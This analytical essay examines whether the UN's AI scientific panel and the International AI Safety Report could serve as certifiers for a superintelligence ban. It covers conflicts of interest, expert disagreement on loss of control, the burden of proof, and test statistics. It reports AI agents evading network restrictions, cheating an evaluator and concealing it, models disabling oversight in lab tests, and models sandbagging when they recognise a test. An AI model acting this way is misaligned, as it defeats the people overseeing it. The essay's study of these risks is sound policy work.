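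The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. The next AI summit follows in Geneva in June. If the International AI Safety Report has a third edition by then, Bengio could be overseeing two major international reviews of AI within weeks of each other. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during its 2027–28 session.

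### The first thematic brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published one thematic brief by the end of September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It covers the events that led the Panel to warn that safeguards were "unravelling". Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

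The brief is the closest the Panel has come to examining a named company's system. Its members relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They did not inspect the agents themselves. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems, but made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, about two months after the incident, which is quick for a scientific body but would be slow if the same agents were still running.

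Under the definition in the Panel's brief, humans have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The usual definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A system with an unreliable off switch might meet the Panel's definition even if engineers could eventually shut it down. A law that used the phrase "loss of control" would have to choose one meaning.

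Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made the most detailed criticism of the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the Panel had chosen this incident first and why it treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the company was at fault for giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate options and leaving its rules weak. They wanted the Panel to put more weight on legal liability.

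They are too harsh on one point, because the Panel's press release says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. But the disagreement affects what a certificate should cover. If the danger lies mainly in the model, an examiner can test the model and certify it. If it lies in how the company runs the model, the certificate has to cover the company's security, staff and procedures, and would lapse when those changed. In the press release, Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, called for "system-level assurance, covering both the AI itself and the system around it". That is probably the right scope, but certifying all of that would require far more access than the Panel had in this case.

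### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Candidates for the Panel must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. This is stricter than the Report's published rules, which call only for transparency about contributors' interests. However, the resolution does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures, and it has no procedure for a member with a conflict to stand aside.

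Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected to this a week after the preliminary report came out. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the Panel had published no declarations from individual members, and that its list of donors gave no amounts or conditions. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps its members' declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

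The Umeå researchers said they had no evidence of improper influence. They wanted the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must stand aside. They and their publisher also had connections to disclose. Virginia Dignum, one of the researchers, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network.

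The dispute sharpened on 25 September, four days after the thematic brief, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the Panel had assessed. The article's headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

Other sources support part of this. The UN's own list names the Omidyar Network Fund as a donor to the Panel. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet. The size of the stake is not public. The Panel's first brief was about a failure at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Nothing suggests that the donation affected the brief, but OpenAI would have obvious grounds to complain of a conflict of interest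 if the Panel had refused it a certificate.

No other outlet seems to have corroborated the alleged tie to OpenAI's funders, and nothing in the UN's donor list points to it. The panel could also be tied to those funders through the organisations where its members work, but outsiders cannot check that without the members' declarations.

The UN's reported acknowledgement that some members have conflicts of interest should not carry much weight by itself. The UN does not seem to have published it, so it is unclear which conflicts it covers. It would also be unsurprising, because the resolution expects members to have conflicts and asks only that they disclose them. Disclosure may be enough for an assessment, since 40 people share the work and readers can compare the text with the published research. A certifier would need a way to keep members from voting on applications from their employers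 or their employers' competitors. Tegmark wants no one from the companies among the judges, so he would presumably remove the four members from technology firms altogether.

### Three people who serve both bodies

The Report and the UN Panel have different secretariats, funders and rules, but Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, are Senior Advisers to the Report. If an exit clause for the ban required a positive finding from both bodies, this overlap could weaken each one's check on the other.

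Three out of 40 is a small share, and Senior Advisers only comment on drafts. Ressa and the other Panel members can also outweigh Bengio, which nobody can do on the Report. But he is the most senior scientist on both, so his support for the ban and his work for LawZero would raise the same objections to the Panel as to the Report.

The two bodies also read much of the same research and sometimes use the same ideas. The UN panel's preliminary report warns of an "evidence dilemma", the International AI Safety Report's term for the choice between acting before evidence of risk is solid and waiting until it may be too late. The term's appearance in both documents does not mean that two groups of scientists arrived at it independently. Similarly, if both bodies judged a superintelligence safe, they might have missed the same flaw because they relied on the same studies and the same chair, and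 the second approval would then add little protection.

A drafter who wants an independent second opinion could require Bengio and anyone else who serves both bodies to take no part in one of the two decisions. A simpler option would be to use only one of the bodies and get the second opinion from another source.

### What the UN Panel has of a certificate

The UN Panel has none of the seven parts of a safety certificate in working order, and pieces of three.

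| Part | What the UN Panel has |
|---|---|
| Object | None. It covers non-military AI in general, though a brief can examine a single incident afterwards. |
| Written standard | None. It reviews safeguards but sets no level of safety that they must reach. |
| Applicant | None. Nobody has to submit evidence, and companies decide what to disclose. |
| Examiner with access | Partial. It has 40 experts with a duty to disclose conflicts, but no right to inspect anything. |
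| Decision rule | Partial. It reports "broad consensus", with no published threshold. |
| Legal effect | None. Governments discuss the annual report but do not have to act on it. |
| Withdrawal | Partial. It can update its reports and briefs, but there is no approval to revoke. |

The Panel's decision rule is weaker than that of the International AI Safety Report, where it is at least clear that the chair decides. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "broad scientific consensus", and the Panel describes its preliminary report as "a broad consensus among its members", so a government could easily treat the second as proof of the first. The Panel's phrase allows any member to reject any single point, which works for a long report because a member can disagree with several of its hundreds of findings and still support the whole. A certificate has only one finding that matters, and the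 Panel has not said whether agreement from 30 of 40 members would be enough.

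## What the two bodies say when experts disagree

Nobody has asked either body whether anyone could build a superintelligence safely. The closest subject both have written about is loss of control, and the experts they rely on disagree deeply about it. How each body handles that disagreement is the best available evidence of what it would do if a government asked for a verdict.

### Loss of control in the 2026 Report

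The 2026 International AI Safety Report has eight pages on loss of control. It says that experts are far apart on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some dismiss the idea as implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe, up to human extinction. The Report does not give a probability, say which group is larger or take a side. It describes the risk as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

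They do try to find out where the experts part ways. In their account, AI systems could escape human control only if three things were true, and experts have different expectations about each:

- The systems are capable of undermining control, for instance by deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans or copying themselves to other computers.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, because somebody directs them to or because they are *misaligned*, meaning that their behaviour conflicts with what their developers or users intend.
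- People deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. A system that can use cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

The evidence on capabilities was mixed. In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and gave false answers when confronted. But the agents available at the time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power.

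On propensity, the International AI Safety Report describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, though its behaviour in training would have looked perfect.

This breakdown is more useful than just saying that experts disagree, because it shows readers what evidence should change their minds, though not how much evidence is enough. Experts have not agreed on which capabilities, at what level, would make loss of control possible, and the writers say it is hard to set the threshold for making safeguards mandatory.

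In September 2026 Bengio, as co-chair of the UN Panel, applied almost the same three conditions to OpenAI's runaway agents. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes him as saying that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". People stopped the agents, so this was not a loss of control in the Report's sense. Evidently, all three conditions can be present to some degree without a loss of control. A certifier that used them as a checklist would need a threshold for each, and nobody has written those thresholds.

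### The same passage in earlier editions

The International AI Safety Report has described the division among experts differently in each edition. The interim report of May 2024, by Bengio and his team, sorted experts into three groups. The 2025 edition, published by the UK government, kept the three groups but changed one word in describing them; e-mc2.gr quotes the sentence in *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The 2026 edition has two groups.

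| Edition | What experts think of loss of control | Why the writers think the disagreement persists |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Implausible; likely; or low-likelihood but severe enough to consider | There is no agreed method for assessing the likelihood |
| January 2025 | Implausible; likely; or "modest-likelihood" but severe enough to warrant attention | The evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate |
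| February 2026 | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention, given the severity | Experts expect different capabilities, propensities and deployment |

The wording changed from "low" to "modest", and a later edition no longer listed the experts who think loss of control is likely as a separate group. None of the three passages gives the number of experts in each group, so readers cannot tell whether opinion shifted or the text was just edited more tightly. A company or government that compared editions to prove a growing consensus would have only these changes in wording as evidence.

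The interim report does contain one clear statement of consensus, that there was "broad agreement among AI experts" that the systems known at the time posed no significant risk of loss of control. This wording is very close to that of the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for "broad scientific consensus". A future edition could therefore, in principle, report the same kind of agreement about a method for building superintelligence.

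The interim report, however, said that because there was little research on the likelihood of losing control, expert opinion could offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". On this view, even a lopsided poll of scientists would evidently not answer the question.

The interim report has a "Differing views" page that records government nominees' objections. Both of its entries are from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found the tone too negative and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more coverage of generative AI's effects on society and of the use of human rights assessments before anyone develops a system.

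Neither entry disputes what the interim report says about the likelihood of losing control. This is weak evidence that the nominees agreed about it, because the report's sentence lists every view and so leaves little to object to. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions show no equivalent section. The contributors to the 2025 edition jointly said that they still disagreed "on several questions, minor and major", but their statement does not name them.

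### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The UN Panel sounds more certain than the International AI Safety Report. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The report does not mention that some experts find loss of control implausible, although the Panel describes its job as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Some of the 40 members may hold that view, since members need not endorse every point.

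The Panel reports disagreement on other subjects, such as the economy, but includes nothing similar for loss of control. Its section on the economy gives forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to 5–7% of extra output, along with the median answer from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters.

The Panel's most useful findings for a certifier are about testing. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, the Panel says, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

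Even a company acting in good faith could get a misleading result. Models increasingly show *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise when they are being tested. They can also deceive, which the Panel defines as systematically misleading people about the model's knowledge, plans or capabilities. A model with both abilities could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous skills, whether or not a person told it to.

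The Panel suggests several remedies, each with a limitation. Examiners can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this helps only if the reasoning is a faithful record. They can train a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest, but for a closed model they need much deeper access from the company. Continuous monitoring after release would catch problems that tests miss, but it would come too late to be useful for a ban on development.

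The Panel's best-known sentence is probably the one in its summary: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The summary adds that evidence of agents already violating instructions is growing. The security section lists three "unsolved problems": making agents behave as intended, stopping them from deceiving evaluators, and keeping them controllable as they become more capable. The governance section says that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped", and that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone.

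None of these sections discusses superintelligence. The word appears once, in a passage on how the meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed. The report comes closer when it warns that AI companies are using AI to write most of their new code, which could speed up progress and lead to systems "that might eventually outsmart humans" and would be harder to control. The section on AI science also predicts "self-improving agents" in the long term, but gives no dates or probabilities and does not discuss whether anyone could make them safe.

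The report ends with a list of seven areas where the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs, the misuse of chemical and biological technology, and whether existing AI rules work. The list omits loss of control, but the Panel calls it a set of examples, so the omission does not prove that its members are confident about that risk. Readers have to guess how confident they are.

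### Looking for a yes or a no

A government lawyer trying to decide from these two documents whether scientists consider safe superintelligence possible could find passages to support either answer.

| Document | Passages that suggest yes | Passages that suggest no |
|---|---|---|
| The Report, 2026 edition | Current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". Some experts find catastrophic outcomes implausible. Researchers have "potentially promising directions" for tackling misalignment. | Alignment "remains an open scientific problem". There is too little evidence to tell how today's capabilities and propensities will scale. |
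| The UN Panel's preliminary report | The shortage of timely evidence is "serious but not insurmountable". "Most instruments needed already exist" for governing AI. Methods for seeing inside models should mature in the medium term. | There are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions. Keeping agents controllable is an unsolved problem. |

There is little support for answering yes. The Report's reassurance is about current systems, and the Report was completed before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. The Panel's remark about instruments concerns AI policy in general, and the Panel cites nothing to support its forecast that methods for seeing inside models will mature.

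Many of the experts who find loss of control implausible may not be saying that superintelligence would be safe. The Report gives two reasons for their view. Some argue that AI systems will never develop the capabilities to escape control, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Superintelligence would by definition have those capabilities, so the first group is in effect predicting that nobody will build it. Only the second group can be counted as saying that it would be safe, and the Report does not say how many experts are in it. A company applying for approval would have every reason to cite both groups as evidence of safety.

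The case for no is stronger but also inconclusive. A lack of guarantees does not show that something is dangerous, since nobody can guarantee that an airliner will not crash. Zvi Mowshowitz, who would accept a superintelligence if the risk were low enough, could read the Panel's sentence and still want to know how large the risk is.

The 2024 interim report makes a more demanding version of the claim, saying that no existing technique could provide "quantitative guarantees" about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. That would matter a lot to Max Tegmark, who wants companies to calculate a failure rate as the builders of nuclear reactors do. But it describes the techniques of May 2024, just as "unsolved" describes the state of research in July 2026 and does not mean that the problem has no solution.

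The lawyer can still conclude, without a certificate, that the condition for lifting the ban is not met. The Statement on Superintelligence keeps the ban in place until a consensus exists, and the Report shows experts widely divided over whether humans would keep control. This reasoning works only while the condition is unmet, because neither document describes what meeting it would look like.

Officials sometimes reach a verdict before the report contains one. At the launch of the preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He presented this as his own lesson from the findings, which is how the system should work.

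Other comments go further than the Panel's report. According to the United Nations, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said that the realities the report describes were now "independently verified". The Panel had reviewed existing research and had not verified anything itself. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. This claim is much broader than the report's sentence about agents and instructions, and the Panel has agreed only to the report. A law that relied on the Panel's findings would need to specify which documents count as findings.

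### Unproven safety and withheld judgment

A body can decline to call a system safe by finding that safety is unproven or by withholding judgment, and the two are easy to confuse. A drug reviewer who reports that the trials are too small to show whether a drug is safe has made a finding about the evidence, while one who reports only that specialists disagree about the drug has withheld judgment. The Panel's statement that control of AI agents is an unsolved problem is a finding that safety is unproven. The Report's statements on the likelihood of loss of control are closer to withheld judgment.

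The Panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident makes a finding about current AI agents but withholds judgment on the larger question of whether humans will lose control of AI. According to the press release, the Panel's members found that stopping the agents was "no assurance" that humans can reliably control AI agents today. They did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did they treat their uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

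If the law requires proof of safety, a ban would stay in place whether the answer is that the evidence is insufficient or that experts disagree, but the first answer is more useful to an applicant. A company can respond to insufficient evidence by collecting more, but it can't address a disagreement unless somebody tells it what the experts disagree about. The Report's three conditions partly identify this. To persuade the doubters, a company could try to show that its system lacks harmful propensities or would never have the access to act on them.

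Neither body has ever taken up the question of superintelligence itself, so politicians on either side of the debate should not cite the bodies' silence as scientific neutrality.

### The case for reporting both sides

Both bodies have a mandate to describe the evidence, including what scientists dispute. The Panel hopes this scientific character will make its findings "resilient to political cycles". Governments that disagree about AI policy can accept the same summary of research more easily than the same verdict.

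The approach probably also helps keep people involved. The Senior Advisers include supporters of the ban, such as Hinton and Russell, and people who disagree with them, such as Narayanan. The Report might well have lost some of these advisers if it had declared loss of control likely or unlikely. Even Seoighe, who disliked the tone of the interim report, could put his objection on record and remain on the panel for the next edition.

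In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that the team had tried to treat disagreement "with intellectual honesty" because examining it helps policymakers and encourages research that might resolve it. When the evidence is inconclusive, an even-handed description may be the most accurate one.

Phrases such as "some experts" and "others" can refer to nine in ten specialists or to a handful, so readers can't tell a majority from a minority. In the 2026 edition, the sentence on experts who consider extinction plausible cites six works and the sentence on those who disagree cites four, but the number of citations doesn't show how many scientists hold each view. The interim report was more precise about economists' views, describing predictions that AI would cause a dramatic fall in the demand for human labour as "relatively fringe" among them. It offered no such guidance on loss of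 control.

Tucker and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about the UN Panel. They think the September brief adopted one disputed reading of the OpenAI incident and so set "a dangerous precedent" for how science informs policy. The preliminary report is open to a similar objection, because it leaves out the experts who doubt that loss of control is plausible. A body that picks one side without saying so can mislead readers more than one that lists both sides without saying how many experts hold each view.

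Defenders of the Report can answer that there is no good way to count the experts on each side. A survey of everyone who publishes on machine learning would include many people who have never studied loss of control, while a survey of specialists would over-represent those who took up the subject because it worried them. Majorities can also be wrong, as many experts were about OpenAI's o3. And policymakers usually learn more from what divides the experts than from a count.

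These answers suit a review of the evidence, but they create a problem for the ban. "Broad scientific consensus" is a claim about how many scientists agree. If the Report is right that such a count would prove little, the Statement on Superintelligence makes the end of the ban depend on the wrong kind of evidence. If the condition stays as it is, someone will have to decide which scientists qualify and count how many of them agree.

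## The evidence dilemma and the burden of proving safety

Counting how many experts think a superintelligence is safe would not tell a government whether it is, because the experts don't have enough evidence. The Report calls the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. Governments can act before the evidence of a risk is solid, or wait until it may be too late.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published, attributes the evidence dilemma to the speed of AI progress, which can make risks appear in leaps. Students' use of AI to cheat, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to limit the harm.

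Bengio and colleagues reworded the dangers of acting early and of waiting in the 2026 edition. They now write that early measures may prove "ineffective or even harmful" and that governments may get stuck with them. Waiting may leave society "vulnerable", but the passages that define the dilemma no longer warn that mitigation could become impossible. That warning best fitted loss of control, where a late response might be useless.

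The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted the term "evidence dilemma" in July 2026 but put more emphasis on the risk of waiting. Its executive summary warns that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to make the important decisions, and does not mention that early rules can do harm. The chapter on governance adds only that governments acting now would do so with "insufficient scientific grounding". A minister who read only the UN Panel's version would probably want to act soon, whereas the International AI Safety Report presents the choice as more even.

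In section 3.1 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain why the evidence is so scarce. They describe ten challenges in four groups:

- Gaps in scientific understanding: developers cannot reliably train a model to behave as they intend, explain its outputs, or predict from tests how it will behave in use.
- Information asymmetries: companies keep much of what they know private, and few outsiders can repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.
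- Market failures: a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and it is unclear who is liable when AI causes harm.
- Institutional and coordination problems: major laws take years while AI improves every month, many services depend on the same few models, and systems built in one country cause harm in others.

A certifier with strong legal powers could obtain some of the private information, but not the evidence needed to fill the gaps in understanding, because nobody has it. Bengio and colleagues repeat the interim report's warning that nobody can yet give numerical guarantees of safety.

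### Deciding now and acting later

The 2025 edition suggests that early warning systems and risk management frameworks may ease the dilemma. An early warning system looks for signs that a dangerous capability is emerging, which gives governments and companies more time to respond.

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Many such frameworks rely on *if-then commitments*. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, then it will restrict who can use the model. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears.

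These commitments work only if someone notices in time that their conditions have been met, and the companies mostly set those conditions themselves. The UN Panel points out that developers set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

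In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers sort risks by whether they require action now. They accept that early precautions are more likely to be counterproductive, but say that waiting for conclusive evidence is "not a viable option for severe harms". They defer work on some other risks until more is known about the capabilities involved, because safeguards are easier to design then. They expect to foresee these risks as long as safety research speeds up in parallel, which is a large assumption.

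The 2025 edition also mentions frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. It lists them next to frameworks that respond to new evidence of risk, although the two kinds treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a company with an if-then commitment may go ahead, while a company that must first show safety has to stop.

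### Who loses when evidence is missing

The *burden of proof* determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is missing. Most products, including most software, go on sale without anyone's permission, and a government that wants to stop them must show that they cause harm. The Statement on Superintelligence would reverse this burden for superintelligence.

| | Critics must show harm | Developers must show safety |
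|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence | Regulators, outside researchers and victims | The developer |
| What happens if there is none | Development continues | The ban stays |
| Who pays if the system was dangerous | The public | Nobody, because nobody built it |
| Who pays if the system was safe | Nobody | The developer, and everyone who would have benefited |
| Who gains from ignorance | The developer | Rivals and opponents of the technology |

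Governments face the evidence dilemma when they have to decide whether to step in before anyone has demonstrated harm. A certifier doesn't face this dilemma. It has to find that someone has demonstrated safety, so it must refuse certification if the evidence is missing.

The dilemma returns when somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. If the standard is too low, the certifier may approve a system that causes a catastrophe. If no developer can ever meet it, the temporary ban becomes permanent without anyone having voted for that. The harm from excessive caution is also easy to overlook, because patients who die of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured won't know that the ban kept the cure from them.

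Some companies have already accepted part of this reversal. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. The companies treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason to add safeguards, but not to withhold the models.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design flaw by email, because the email may help the other side in a lawsuit. A company can therefore benefit from not writing things down when critics have to prove harm. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to investigate, but also a reason to show the examiner only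 favorable results.

Companies in several industries carry this burden by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies the idea to catastrophic risks from AI and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
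- Trustworthiness: it could, but it would not.
- Deference: other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The developer of a superintelligence could hardly argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the developer relied on the judgment of AI advisors instead, it would have to show that those advisors could be trusted. The remaining arguments are that people can control a system that outperforms them at nearly everything, or that the system is trustworthy enough to behave safely without being contained.

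Developers have little practice with the argument from trustworthiness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. Google DeepMind argued only that scheming could not lead to severe harm when Google used the model internally, with its own oversight in place. The researchers who examined the case knew of no safety case arguing that a model is safe in every setting because it is aligned. So the argument a certifier of superintelligence would most need does not seem to exist even for today's models.

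### How many clean tests are enough

A certifier could try to set a numerical standard of evidence. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values.

Suppose that going ahead now, rather than waiting, brings a gain of 1 unit, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected loss is 1,000 × *p*. Going ahead is worthwhile only if this is less than 1, so *p* has to be below 0.1%.

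The gain is only what people would lose by waiting, because most of the value of superintelligence would still be available if the ban ended later. Someone who thinks each year of delay leads to millions of deaths would choose a ratio below 1,000, while someone who counts the loss of all future generations would choose a far higher one.

Now suppose that the examiner runs *n* independent trials and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the highest *p* for which that chance is at least 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the examiner needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

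| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to the gain | Highest acceptable probability | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1% | About 300 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

By the same arithmetic, a short record of success proves little. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say these successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Even the 24 flights the whole shuttle fleet had completed by then could not exclude a rate of nearly 12%.

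Three thousand trials sounds manageable for software that can run day and night, but there are several catches:

- A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, so the system no longer qualifies.
- A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% still has a 5% chance of a clean run. If its developer can start again after each failure, it will more likely than not get a clean run within 14 attempts. The examiner therefore has to count every attempt, including those the company made in private.
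- The limit of 0.1% applies to the whole decision to go ahead, not to each task. If the system would have a million separate opportunities to cause a catastrophe, its failure rate per opportunity must be about one in a billion, which takes about three billion clean trials.

Nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, so examiners have to stage situations in which a dangerous system would reveal itself without causing harm, for instance by offering it what looks like a way to escape. The reliability of the result depends on how well they stage these situations.

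### Systems that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent of each other and that they resemble real use. Neither assumption is safe for AI.

Three thousand versions of the same test may amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A model could refuse such requests thousands of times in the present tense and still have this flaw. The runs may not even be separate, since OpenAI's runaway agents communicated between them.

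Tests can also miss problems even when a model is not hiding anything. Bengio and colleagues describe models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. The 2025 edition reports that users got around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release.

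Evaluation awareness makes these problems much worse, because a system that can recognize a test may behave differently in it than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that since the 2025 edition, models more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. In experiments, models have already underperformed on tests in the way the UN Panel warned of in July.

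Suppose that a system recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in them. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1% instead of 0.1%. The examiner could restore the 0.1% bound with 30,000 clean trials, but only if they knew that the share was 90%. If the system recognises every test, no number of clean trials is enough.

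A superintelligence would presumably be better at spotting tests than its examiners are at disguising them, so a cautious certifier would have to assume that it recognises nearly all of them. For a while, systems that people can still fool might always behave well because they are never quite sure whether they are being watched, but that uncertainty is a weak basis for certifying a system that people cannot fool.

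If a system tries to escape during a test, the examiner has good grounds for refusing the certificate, but the examiner learns much less from a system that behaves perfectly. Behavioural tests could therefore justify keeping the ban, but they could not by themselves justify lifting it.

The rest of the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal that safety cases rely on capability tests in the short term and on mathematical models and formal proofs later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven kinds of evidence, including formal methods, a model's inner mechanisms and records of its operation. It mainly calls for evidence, beyond good behaviour in tests, that safeguards keep working over time.

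Of these, proofs and inspection of a model's internals are the most promising for a certifier because they do not depend on the system's cooperation, but both are immature. Bengio and colleagues say that current methods for explaining a model's inner workings require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and researchers have been arguing about the burden of proof in AI for several years, usually under the name "evidence-based policy". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, saying the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture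 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a more moderate position that year. They argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks if they adopt "highly committal" policies, but they did not oppose regulation. They proposed that researchers first classify the risks, then study how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies, and plan when to use each one.

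Casper and colleagues answered these arguments in a February 2025 paper. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but think the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

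They also compare the calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which argued for decades that the science was too uncertain to justify action. They point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose these ties. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because tobacco companies were disputing harms that had already killed many people, whereas superintelligence has caused no deaths.

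In their best argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, while *process* rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

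Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for gathering information, including risk assessments by independent outsiders, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United Kingdom one. Some object that the rules would burden companies, but Casper and colleagues note that the leading developers had already promised to take the most demanding of these measures. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is a proper use of evidence.

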